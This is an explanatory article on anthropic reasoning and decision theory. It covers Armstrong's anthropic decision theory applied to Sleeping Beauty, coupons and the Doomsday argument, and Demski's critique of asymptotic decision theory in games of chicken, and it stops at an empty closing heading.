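# Abram Demski on anthropic reasoning, and the two decision theories called ADT

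## Sleeping Beauty and Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Anthropic reasoning deals with what to believe and do when your own place in the world is part of the question. It gets difficult when you may be one of several copies, or awake on one of several days you cannot tell apart. Abram Demski, who researches the foundations of rational agency, has written about it mainly through decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

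Two proposals share the initials ADT. Anthropic decision theory is a method for making choices when there are copies of you, without first assigning a probability to being any one of them. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated a first version in 2011 and a technical report in September 2017. Asymptotic decision theory is a decision procedure built on logical inductors (algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time). Demski's 2017 post *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* is about asymptotic decision theory, not Armstrong's theory.

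### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Much of the debate over anthropic reasoning centers on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is, and later put her back to sleep. If the coin fell heads, that is her only awakening. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the procedure in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin fell heads?

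Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking and should keep the credence (degree of belief) she already had. The general rule behind this answer is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you give each possible world its ordinary probability, then treat yourself as a random draw from the observers within that world. Beauty gives tails 1/2 and splits that half evenly between Monday and Tuesday, which makes her 3/4 sure that today is Monday. SSA also needs a reference class, the set of observers who count for the draw. Here the class can be all of Beauty's awakenings.

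Thirders answer 1/3. Beauty could be in any of three situations (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails). These situations feel exactly alike to her, and each belongs to a world with probability 1/2, so she gives each 1/3. This follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist, so each world's probability is weighted by the number of observers in your situation it contains.

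Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday. Under the normal update, a thirder's credence in heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which looks right for a fair coin, while a halfer's rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which looks strange. Some halfers, called "double halfers", keep 1/2 both times and have to explain why the normal update doesn't apply.

Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, judges that thirders are probably the majority but sees no consensus coming, and offers a new argument for their position. In it, Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin fell, and while dreaming she should give 1/4 to each combination of day and coin. Then she wakes up, which rules out the combination of Tuesday and heads and leaves three equally likely cases. A halfer has to reject either the credences in the dream or an ordinary update. This is a strong argument about what Beauty should believe,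 but Armstrong's complaint is that even a correct answer about belief doesn't settle what she should do.

### Why Armstrong starts from decisions

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when you are, as opposed to what the world is like. To act on them, Beauty also needs a decision rule, and there are several to choose from.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had taken. The two theories recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone, and an open box beside it holds a small sum. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since nothing she does now can change what is inside. An evidential decision theorist takes only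 the closed box, because people who do that tend to get the large sum. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that this amounts to managing the news, and that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) find this charge questionable in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, because if you want to know how much you would get from an act, you should look at the worlds where you perform it.

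Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the forum LessWrong in 2009. A UDT agent uses its prior, from before any observation, to judge which policy is best, and takes the act that policy prescribes.

Beauty can be pretty sure that if she wakes twice, she will decide the same way both times. A causal decision theorist ignores the choice made in the other awakening, because her own choice doesn't cause it, while an evidential decision theorist takes it into account. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally acts like a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. So you can't infer either her theory of probability or her theory of choice from her behaviour alone.

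He also thinks that the usual arguments for having probabilities at all fail here. Long-run frequencies give the thirder's answer if you count how often Beauty is right per awakening, and the halfer's if you count per experiment. Philosophers also use Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, to argue against incoherent credences. For a Dutch book against Beauty to work, the losses from different awakenings have to add up to a loss for someone, and whether they do depends on how much Beauty, at each awakening, cares about herself at the others.

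Armstrong therefore uses only what halfers and thirders agree on, including the coin's ordinary probability, Beauty's utility function, the fact that her copies are identical, and standard expected-utility reasoning in cases without copies.

### The coupon

At every awakening, someone offers Beauty a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin fell tails. What is the most she should pay for each coupon?

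First suppose that Beauty cares about a single cause and that all her winnings go to it. On Sunday she can work out which buying rule she would like her later selves to follow. If the coin falls heads she buys once and loses x. If it falls tails she buys twice, because the two awakenings can't tell themselves apart, and gains 1 − x each time. The expected gain is

0.5(−x) + 0.5 · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

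which is positive below 2/3. So she wants her later selves to buy at any price under about 67p. A thirder betting on a single coupon would name the same price, but Beauty got there with a plain 1/2 for the coin. The tails world counts for more because more money changes hands in it.

Armstrong's principle of anthropic diachronic consistency explains why Beauty, waking on Monday, should follow Sunday's rule. The principle says that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty could commit herself by leaving money in escrow, or just by resolving to be consistent. On Monday, however, she can't bind herself for Tuesday, because the drug will make her forget the commitment.

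In the incubator variant of the puzzle, there is no Sunday. A machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, in identical rooms, so nobody exists beforehand to commit anyone to a choice. Armstrong introduces a principle he calls irrelevant outside details, under which identical agents facing identical choices, with identical consequences and probabilities, should decide alike in two problems, however the problems came about. To motivate it, he imagines a Beauty who has also forgotten everything before Monday. It seems she would not pay to get those memories back for long enough to make her decision, because she could not use anything in them. So the people in the incubator also buy at prices below 2/3.

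A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, does the same sums and names the same price. An average utilitarian doesn't. If Beauty averages over her awakenings, two gains of 1 − x count as one, and the expected value is

0.5(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − x.

The averaging Beauty buys only at prices below 50p, as a halfer would. At 60p she expects to lose 10p, while the adding Beauty expects to gain 10p. The two agree on every fact about the experiment.

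Suppose Beauty averages over Ω other people as well as her own copies. The gain after tails becomes 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) and the loss after heads x/(1 + Ω), so she breaks even at x = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is 1/2 with no other people, about 0.65 with ten, and almost 2/3 with a large population. Halfers' probabilities shift in the same way when they enlarge the reference class, and many people think the boundary of that class is arbitrary. For Armstrong, the reference class corresponds to the set of people an agent cares about. That makes the shift easier to accept, since we would expect an average utilitarian's choices to depend on whom she averages over.

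### Selfish Beauties

The consistency principle requires shared preferences, so it no longer applies when each copy cares only about herself. Two selfish copies can both think "everything to me!" and still want different things, because "me" refers to a different person for each of them.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, got around this with another axiom, which he later renamed irrelevant inside details. If two situations have the same setup, the same possible combinations of decisions and the same utilities for each agent in every combination, the agents should make the same decisions in both. A selfish Beauty who buys gets −x after heads and 1 − x after tails, as an averaging Beauty does, so his 2011 answer for selfish agents was 1/2.

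By 2017 Armstrong had distinguished two kinds of selfishness, physical and psychological. Suppose the two possible copies are called Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be that one. If it lands tails, both exist. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so she cares about nothing in a world where only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts whoever exists after heads as herself, but after tails she still ignores the other copy. The table shows what Beauty gets from the rule of buying at price x.

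| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Buys below | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The physically selfish column is worth exactly half the total utilitarian one in expectation, and halving every utility changes no decision, so the price is again 2/3. Armstrong takes the split as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept. It might equally suggest that the answers depend heavily on his axiom. A causal decision theorist would object to the axiom because it treats the copies' decisions as linked. Armstrong's defence is that all selfish agents would benefit if everyone followed it, which is a much weaker argument than the one he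 can give for the consistency principle.

Commenters on the 2011 post, who do not include Demski, also challenged the selfish case. Wei Dai asked about a selfish Beauty in the incubator who learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails, and who can buy a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Armstrong replied that before she learns her room, she would want to commit to paying up to £2/3, because after tails there is a 50% chance that someone else is in Room 1 and has to pay. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she will pay only up to £1/2, because she would be the one paying after tails. Learning her room has changed what she wants as well as what she knows. If she breaks the earlier commitment, a clever trader may be able to money-pump her.

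Wei Dai then posed a case without copies. A hundred strangers are in an experiment. The organisers toss a coin, tell 99 of them truthfully how it landed, and tell the other the opposite. You hear "heads". Intuitively, a ticket that pays £1 on heads is worth almost 99p to you. But if a selfish agent should decide like someone who averages over only the people she might be, those who heard "heads", then she would pay only 50p, in effect ignoring very good evidence. Armstrong answered that averaging over all hundred people gives 99p, and that anyone who restricts the average must account for how many more people hear "heads" when the coin lands heads. He called this a preliminary thought, and they continued the discussion in private chat.

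A commenter writing as Manfred gave a counterexample to the axiom itself. If a second coin toss puts the two tails copies in separate worlds, the averaging price rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although no selfish copy's stakes have changed. Armstrong responded by tightening the axiom so that "same setup" requires the same worlds with the same number of people in each. This blocks the counterexample but doesn't explain why a purely selfish agent should care how many people share her world.

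### Agents who are not identical

So far every copy has reasoned in exactly the same way, and everyone has known it. To cover agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. "We will both choose the same" is a linking, and so is "we will choose opposite ways". A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true.

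The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both believe they will make the same choice, each compares joint cooperation with joint defection and cooperates, so the belief is true. If both believe they will make opposite choices, each prefers to be the one who defects, so both defect and the belief is false.

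An anthropic decision theory agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the various worlds. For identical Beauties, this gives the prices above. In Armstrong's example with non-identical Beauties, each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p extra. "We will decide the same" is then false as a general linking, because at some prices just above 2/3, a copy who likes the colour and believes the linking will buy, while one who doesn't care about the colour will refuse. The agents can still use a restricted linking, that they will decide the same at any price below 2/3 or above 2/3 plus 5p. Between those prices, they must decide without it.

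Armstrong claims less for the theory's extension to non-identical agents. These agents can disagree about who should get the larger share of the gains from cooperating, so they have to bargain. He assumes that some agreed way of dividing the gains exists but doesn't specify one, which leaves the extension incomplete. He presents the extension as a practical proposal and doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

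### The Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument

Nick Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. In this thought experiment, the physical evidence leaves two theories equally likely. In one, the universe has a trillion observers, and in the other it has a trillion trillion trillion. Before physicists can run the experiment that would decide between them, a philosopher announces that the larger universe is almost certain because it has so many more observers, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one.

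Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe has one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. If they are total utilitarians, they should accept those odds. They still consider the two theories of physics equally likely, but in the larger universe a trillion trillion of them win the same bet, so the total payoff is enormous. If they are selfish, the other winners don't matter to them, and they bet at even odds. (The decisions of selfish and altruistic philosophers in the same universe would not be linked, since the two groups would decide differently even if they believed they were linked.) The even odds depend on the philosophers being psychologically selfish, though. A physically selfish philosopher is far more likely to exist in the larger universe, and by the reasoning in the table should bet much as the total utilitarian does. Armstrong's approach therefore makes the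 paradox milder but doesn't remove it for every selfish agent.

The Doomsday argument is a problem for SSA. If you are a random draw from all humans who will ever live, your early place in the sequence is less surprising if few humans come after you, so extinction is probably closer than you thought. Armstrong turns this into a choice between two coupons, one that pays £1 if event X happens and one that pays £1 if event Y happens. X and Y are independent, and each has probability p. X ensures humanity's survival, for a total of Ω humans. Without X, the total is a smaller number, ω.

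To an average utilitarian, the X coupon is worth p/Ω, because it pays out only in a crowded world. The Y coupon is worth more, p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω], because it sometimes pays out when there are fewer people to average over. With p at 1/2 and Ω ten times ω, the Y coupon is worth five and a half times as much. The average utilitarian therefore seems to expect extinction, although she gives survival the same probability as everyone else. A total utilitarian is indifferent between the coupons. Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of extinction is an artifact of averaging, and that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply.

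### Morality, and the debt to updateless decision theory

One objection, raised in discussion on LessWrong, is that this approach mixes anthropics with morality, when a theory of where you are in the world shouldn't depend on whether you are a total or an average utilitarian.

The reply is that any decision depends on values, with or without copies. Suppose agent A has to guess a coin toss. If A correctly guesses heads, A gets $100, but if A correctly guesses tails, two strangers, B and C, get $100 each. Nobody is copied or loses any memories, but you can't say what A should guess until you know how much A cares about B and C. Anthropic decision theory also takes values as an input, and it outputs a betting price. To turn that price into a probability, you would have to decide how much a reward to two copies is worth compared with a reward to one.

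That seems right as a defence of a decision theory, but it won't persuade someone like Ackermans, who asks what Beauty should believe before anybody has offered her a bet. Armstrong's answer is that the question has no good answer in these cases. The coupon prices show that Beauty can make decisions without an answer, but they don't prove that there isn't a good one.

Armstrong claims little novelty for the theory. In his announcement of the technical report, *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, he described it as "basically a piece of UDT applied to anthropic problems". In the Sunday calculation, Beauty uses the coin's prior probability to pick the buying rule that looks best before the experiment starts, then sticks to it when she wakes, as UDT recommends. Armstrong claims that his theory has the advantage of generally needing fewer and more natural assumptions than full UDT.

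## Asymptotic decision theory and Demski's criticism of it

Asymptotic decision theory, the other ADT, is for agents that can reason about their own source code but can't finish all the relevant calculations before they have to act. The agent has to learn how the world would respond to each action it might take. It already knows who it is and which round of a game it is playing, so the theory doesn't involve self-locating belief.

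The theory relies on logical inductors, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Logical Induction*. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, including claims about what long computations will output. *Logical Induction* treats these probabilities as market prices, so if a statement has a probability of 50%, a note paying $1 if it is proven costs 50 cents. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit its prices. Since an agent is also a computation, a logical inductor can estimate what the agent will do and how much it will earn.

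### The two algorithms

In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski describes the theory as two algorithms, SADT and DDT. SADT receives the decision problem as an "embedder", a function with a slot for the agent. If you put a strategy in the slot, the function returns a payoff. SADT estimates the payoff for each strategy in a set, then copies the one with the highest estimate. The question "what would I get if I did that?" becomes a mathematical question about the function's output.

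In the real world nobody hands the agent this function, so DDT has to learn it. DDT has a list of candidate embedders and checks each of them against reality. For an embedder F, it puts the agent itself in the slot and compares the result with the payoff U that the agent really gets:

|E[F(agent)] − E[U]| < δ.

Here E is the logical inductor's expectation and δ is a tolerance that shrinks towards zero. DDT picks the embedder with the highest attainable score among those that pass, and gives that embedder to SADT.

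Optimism helps the agent learn. If it acts on an embedder that is too optimistic, it does worse than it expected and has a reason to drop that embedder. An agent that relied on an overly pessimistic embedder might never try a good option, and so never discover that the embedder was wrong.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

The theory's main success is in handling Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is no more powerful than the agent, and the agent may be able to work out the prediction before choosing. In the version in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Taking action 2 (both boxes) pays $1,000. Whichever action it takes, the agent also receives a million dollars multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to action 1 (one box).

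The standard approach, logical inductor decision theory (LIDT), does badly here. An LIDT agent estimates what it would earn from each action. To get data on actions it would normally avoid, it explores by occasionally acting at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that a predictor of similar power can't tell in advance when the agent will explore, so the prediction doesn't depend on whether the agent explores.

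Suppose the predictor is 99% confident that the agent will take action 1. The agent gets $990,000 if it takes action 1 and $991,000 if it explores action 2. It learns that action 2 always brings an extra $1,000, and takes it more often. The predictor learns to expect action 2, and the agent ends up with about $1,000 a round.

SADT compares whole strategies instead. If it puts "always take action 1" in the slot, the predictor in the embedder learns to expect action 1, and the payoff is about a million dollars. If it puts in "always take action 2", the payoff is about $1,000. SADT therefore copies the first strategy, without any exploration. The *Improved Writeup* gives a 90% probability that the same feature handles two related problems, Parfit's Hitchhiker and XOR Blackmail. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him afterwards.

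### Demski's crash

In a game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash, the worst outcome for both. Demski argued that two asymptotic decision theory agents would crash.

Suppose SADT uses an embedder that puts the strategy it is testing in the role of player 1. Player 2 is a new SADT agent that knows which strategy it faces. Against "always go straight", this player 2 learns to swerve, so going straight looks like the winning strategy. The real player 2 reasons the same way, so both go straight, each in effect assuming that it moves first.

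A quick explanation is that the game of chicken falls outside the conditions under which the theory guarantees good results. Demski accepts this but finds it uninteresting, because it doesn't explain why the theory fails outside those conditions.

He then considers whether SADT is wrong to assume that it can get what another agent gets by copying that agent's strategy. This would be a serious problem, because SADT relies on the same assumption to win the million dollars in Agent Simulates Predictor. A more realistic agent would notice, as LIDT does, that taking both boxes pays more on this particular round, and would end up with less money. So any repair would probably undo the theory's main success.

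Demski doesn't think this explanation is quite right either, because SADT only uses the embedder it receives and wouldn't crash with a different one. He compares three embedders.

| Embedder | Who is player 2? | If you put in "go straight" | If you put in the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Another copy of whatever you put in | Both crash | The real game |
| Spoofer | An agent that thinks it faces whatever you put in | Player 2 swerves | The real game |
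| Delusion | An agent that thinks it faces an asymptotic decision theory agent, whatever you put in | Player 2 does what it does in the real game | The real game |

Demski didn't choose the name "delusion" for this embedder and would have called it the real embedder. He kept the name because it is debatable which embedder represents the situation better.

All three pass DDT's check because each gives the real game when the agent itself is in the slot. DDT then picks the most optimistic one, the spoofer, and SADT goes straight.

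Demski isn't certain which part of DDT to blame, and concedes that the optimistic choice may make less sense than it seems to. But he thinks the reality check is faulty. DDT tests the embedder with the agent in the slot, then relies on what the embedder implies about a different input, the policy of going straight. He would instead require the embedder to match reality when the policy the agent finally selects is in the slot. The spoofer would fail this test, because it implies that going straight leads to a win, when in reality going straight leads to a crash.

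A commenter suggested a similar coherence condition. If SADT responds to embedder F by picking policy π, then approximately

E[F(π)] = E[F(DDT)] = E[U].

In Demski's chicken game, the spoofer satisfies the right-hand equality, which is the existing check, but violates the left-hand one. The commenter thought the condition was necessary for reasonable counterfactuals, but not obviously sufficient.

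Demski also doubted that the repaired theory would still be a distinct proposal. He wrote that the new check "might just turn it into an LIDT-like thing", but he hadn't worked this out, and he warned that many of his explanations were sketchy. He had another reason besides the crash to distrust the optimistic learning. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, his post from May 2017, gives the example of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, where asymptotic decision theory doesn't learn the counterfactual structure we would like.

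### The reply

The *Improved Writeup*, which a different author posted in September 2018, reports that researchers had set the theory aside for quite a while because of the chicken problem. It argues that the agents don't crash after all.

Suppose an agent with all three embedders settles on going straight. It crashes in every round, although according to the spoofer it should win. Eventually the spoofer fails the reality check and the agent stops using it. Swerving is the better choice under both the copy and delusion embedders, so the agent swerves, which contradicts the assumption. On this account, Demski's argument used the name "player 2" for two different agents. The player 2 inside the spoofer has only one embedder, in which it faces a driver who always goes straight, while the real player 2 chooses among three embedders.

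Demski's point was that the spoofer passes the check. It fails here, apparently because the two posts give embedders different inputs. Demski's embedders take whole agents, so the spoofer can give one result for a simple program that always goes straight and another for a sophisticated agent that ends up doing the same. In the *Improved Writeup*, embedders take actions, so anyone who always goes straight gets the same score, however they reached the decision. If the spoofer implies a win for going straight, it therefore implies a win for the agent too, and the crashes prove it wrong.

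The reply therefore works for the 2018 version of the theory, but it doesn't refute Demski's argument about embedders that can respond to how an agent thinks. The original paper on the theory required embedders to be continuous, so that agents with nearly the same behaviour get nearly the same score. This requirement would also exclude Demski's spoofer.

### The evil problem and other faults

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* also finds several faults that Demski's post doesn't mention. One is in a theorem from the original paper about the "argmax agent", which copies whichever strategy scores best in a given embedder (SADT's role in Demski's description). According to the theorem, this agent dominates every strategy on its list, meaning that its average shortfall per round relative to any of them shrinks to zero over time.

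The theorem was meant for "fair" problems, in which all agents who take the same action get the same payoff. The "evil problem", which the writeup credits to a user called drnickbone, is fair in this sense, but agents with one particular decision theory still do worse. You may take one of two boxes, one plain and one shiny, and you would pay $10 to own the shiny box itself. A predictor works out which box your decision theory would take, leaves it empty and puts $1,000 in the other. If you expect whichever box you take to be empty, you may as well take the shiny one. People with other decision theories can follow this reasoning, take the plain box and collect $1,000.

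The argmax agent does badly in the same way. After each round it can calculate what the other box would have paid, and that box always had the money. It ends up taking each box about half the time. Each constant strategy ("always plain" or "always shiny") appears to be worth a little over $500 a round, while the agent averages about $5.

A simpler counterexample uses the original paper's own choice rule. You have to match the move of an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as you do. Always making either move scores 1. Since the two moves are equally good, the choice rule mixes them half and half, so you match your opponent only half the time and score 0.5. The proof assumed that if two strategies score equally well, an agent who mixes them will behave like either one.

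To exclude the evil problem, the writeup proposes a stricter notion of fairness. An embedder is "regret-free" if, in the long run, the agent that optimises for it does at least as well in it as an agent that optimises for any other embedder, so being wrong about the world is never an advantage. This still allows a version of the evil problem in which the predictor punishes every agent equally, whatever its decision theory. According to the writeup, even this definition is inadequate for general use, because some regret-free environments systematically favour the argmax agent over another decision theory.

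The theory also works only with a finite list of embedders. For example, there could be infinitely many hypotheses about a button, one for each number of electric shocks, starting from zero, that it gives before every further press brings a reward. If the button only ever gives shocks, the optimistic agent keeps pressing it, because there is always a hypothesis left on which the next press brings a reward.

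The theory also doesn't naturally handle sequences of choices, because it optimises each choice separately. The original paper's guarantees were even narrower and didn't cover predicting a sequence of bits. The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor asks you for money after a coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have rewarded you, but only if you are someone who pays.

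### The optimality conjecture

The *Improved Writeup* left open the conjecture that, if all the embedders on the list are regret-free, an asymptotic decision theory agent will do at least as well in the long run as the argmax agent for any embedder that keeps passing the reality check.

The author suspected that this was false, because of another game of chicken. The agent gets 1 if it goes straight and the other driver swerves, 0 if they crash, and 0.8 if it swerves. It can also use a random number generator to swerve 90% of the time. The agent's list contains the copy and delusion embedders but not the spoofer.

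In the copy embedder, both drivers follow the same policy. The best option is to randomise, which pays

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

If the agent always does this, however, the delusion embedder becomes more attractive. The delusion embedder treats the other driver's behaviour as given, and going straight against someone who swerves 90% of the time is worth 0.9. But if the agent always uses the delusion embedder, the other driver, who is an identical agent, goes straight more often. The delusion embedder's best option is then worth only 0.8, and the copy embedder looks better again.

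The agent can settle into using the copy embedder 90% of the time and the delusion embedder 10% of the time. The other driver then swerves with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so going straight is worth 0.81 in the delusion embedder, which ties it with the copy embedder. In reality, the two drivers always pick the same embedder in each round, so whenever they pick delusion, both go straight and crash. The agent's average is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.081 less than if it always used the copy embedder. Both embedders correctly give 0.729 when the agent itself is in the slot, so the reality check removes neither.

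In September the author couldn't show that the delusion embedder was regret-free, so this didn't yet count as a disproof. A month later, the same author's *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) treated chicken as a counterexample to the conjecture as stated. So these agents do crash in some games of chicken. In this one they crash in only a tenth of the rounds, and the cause is an embedder that Demski had expected to prevent crashes.

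The follow-up post repairs the conjecture by adding a filter that compares two estimates of an embedder's value. The first is calculated with the recommended action in the slot, and the second with the agent itself in the slot, assuming that it has chosen this embedder. In the example, the delusion embedder gets 0.81 on the first estimate and 0 on the second, because the other driver will have chosen the same embedder. The post notes that this gap resembles Demski's own criterion for when causal and evidential decision theory diverge.

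Estimates that assume an unlikely choice can be badly wrong. A rich trader in the logical inductor's market could bet that an embedder would do terribly if the agent chose it. The agent would then avoid the embedder, the bet would be void, and the trader could repeat it the next day. The filter therefore multiplies the gap by the probability that the agent chooses the embedder. The agent can still use the delusion embedder, but only with negligible probability.

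With this filter and an improved reality check, the author proved a version of the conjecture. The proof requires the true environment to pass both filters, and the logical inductor's estimates of the relevant payoffs to become accurate on average. It still requires a finite list of embedders. If the list grows, the tolerances have to shrink fast enough to keep the total error small, but if they shrink too fast, even the true environment fails the check. The author didn't know how fast they could shrink before that happened.

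The new filter is similar to what Demski had asked for in 2017, and it raised his worry about LIDT again. A commenter under *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* knew of no example in which the repaired theory outperforms LIDT. (The commenter is probably Demski, since he mentions his own proof that causal and evidential decision theory agree under certain assumptions, and Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, discusses the assumptions of such an argument.) An LIDT agent's own estimates for each action, used as an embedder, always pass both filters. Any other embedder that passes can differ from those estimates only about actions it doesn't recommend, so it can't offer a higher score, and the optimistic choice gives the same result as LIDT.

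The commenter also thought that doing as well as the argmax agent was a poor standard, because that agent may take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee its exploration. In that case, an agent guaranteed to do as well could still fail to win the million dollars.

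## How SIA and SSA combine with causal and evidential decision theory

In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Demski argued that an agent can update on what it sees and still make the choices recommended by UDT, which doesn't update at all. To do this, the agent must reason about its own location using SIA if it follows causal decision theory, or SSA if it follows evidential decision theory. Armstrong had already pointed out that these two combinations generally lead to the same choices. Demski later corrected his claim that these are also UDT's choices, and said he no longer endorses the direction the post advocates, although he still endorses most of its specific observations.

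### The absent-minded driver

A driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Since he can't tell the exits apart, he has to continue with the same probability p at each.

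Before he sets off, the expected value of his trip is

4p(1 − p) + p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. This is the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected value as judged before the problem begins.

Now suppose he has adopted this policy and finds himself at an exit. SIA weights each exit by how often he expects to be there. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on 2/3 of trips, so he gives 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. CDT evaluates the choice in front of him and takes it for granted that he will follow the policy at any other exit. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He has no reason to depart from his policy. (Both values are above 4/3 because SIA counts the trips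 that reach the second exit twice, and those trips are better on average.)

### Taylor's theorem

Demski took the general result from Jessica Taylor, who proved it for what she calls memoryless Cartesian environments. In these problems, an agent repeatedly sees something, acts and forgets, so its policy can depend only on what it sees now. Newcomb's problem fits this format if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. The agent might be that copy, in which case its choice causes the predictor to fill the closed box or leave it empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the case where the closed box may hold $1,000,000 and the open box holds $1,000. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, CDT values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both.

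Taylor proves that CDT with SIA can endorse every ex ante optimal policy in such a problem. She considers a small change to the policy that makes the agent slightly more likely to choose act A, and slightly less likely to choose act B, whenever it makes a certain observation. To find the effect on the ex ante value, she takes each situation in which the agent could be making that observation, multiplies the advantage of A over B there by the number of times the agent expects to be in that situation, and adds up the results. SIA weights the situations by the same expected numbers of visits. So if CDT with SIA prefers A to B, a small shift from B to A raises the ex ante value, and the original policy can't have been optimal.

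The derivative of the driver's ex ante value with respect to p is 4 − 6p. Under CDT with SIA, the expected value of continuing minus that of exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), where 1 + p is the number of exits the driver expects to see. Both expressions are zero at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein, who introduced the driver problem, had proved the same kind of result in 1997.

The theorem doesn't hold in reverse, because a policy that no small change improves may still be much worse than a very different one. Wei Dai gave an example in the comments on Demski's post, with the payoffs changed so that the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving on 2. The driver should never exit. But if he expects to exit every time, he is certain that he is at the first exit and that continuing would only take him to the second, where he would exit and get nothing, so he exits now. CDT with SIA even permits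 continuing with probability 1/4, which is the worst policy available, with an expected value of 0.875 compared with 2 for never exiting.

### Oesterheld's argument and Wei Dai's correction

Caspar Oesterheld responded to Taylor with a parallel argument for combining EDT with SSA. His version of SSA, the double halfers' rule, uses the smallest possible reference class, which contains only observers in exactly your situation.

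When Wei Dai couldn't follow the argument, Oesterheld worked it through for the driver. Each possible trip keeps its ordinary probability, and if a trip reaches two exits, the driver splits its probability equally between them. Under EDT, he treats p as his policy at both exits, so he multiplies the probability of each combination of trip and location by the trip's payoff and adds the results. Both halves of a split trip have the same payoff, so splitting doesn't change the total. That total is 4p(1 − p) + p², the ex ante value, so he chooses p = 2/3. Oesterheld credited Rachael Briggs and Wolfgang Schwarz with making the point earlier.

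In Wei Dai's variant, the evidential driver compares always exiting with always continuing, and continues. EDT with SSA can therefore coordinate copies that see the same thing, which CDT with SIA can't do, but it can't coordinate copies that see different things. Suppose Beauty is certain to wake on both days, sees a red light on Monday and a green one on Tuesday, and wins a prize only if she presses a button both times. If pressing carries a small penalty and she expects not to press on green, she has no reason to press on red. Likewise, if she expects not to press on red, she has no reason to press on green.

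Wei Dai thought that the original version of UDT, which chooses an act for the current observation, could probably coordinate agents who see different things. Some cases seemed to need UDT 1.1, a later version that chooses the whole policy at once. He ranked UDT first, EDT with SSA second and CDT with SIA third. Demski agreed, and edited the post to say that his equation was "really not correct". In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues treat the two pairings as equilibrium concepts, which is more accurate than equating them with UDT. In an equilibrium, the agent has no reason to deviate, but a better equilibrium may exist.

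### What Demski concluded about counterfactuals

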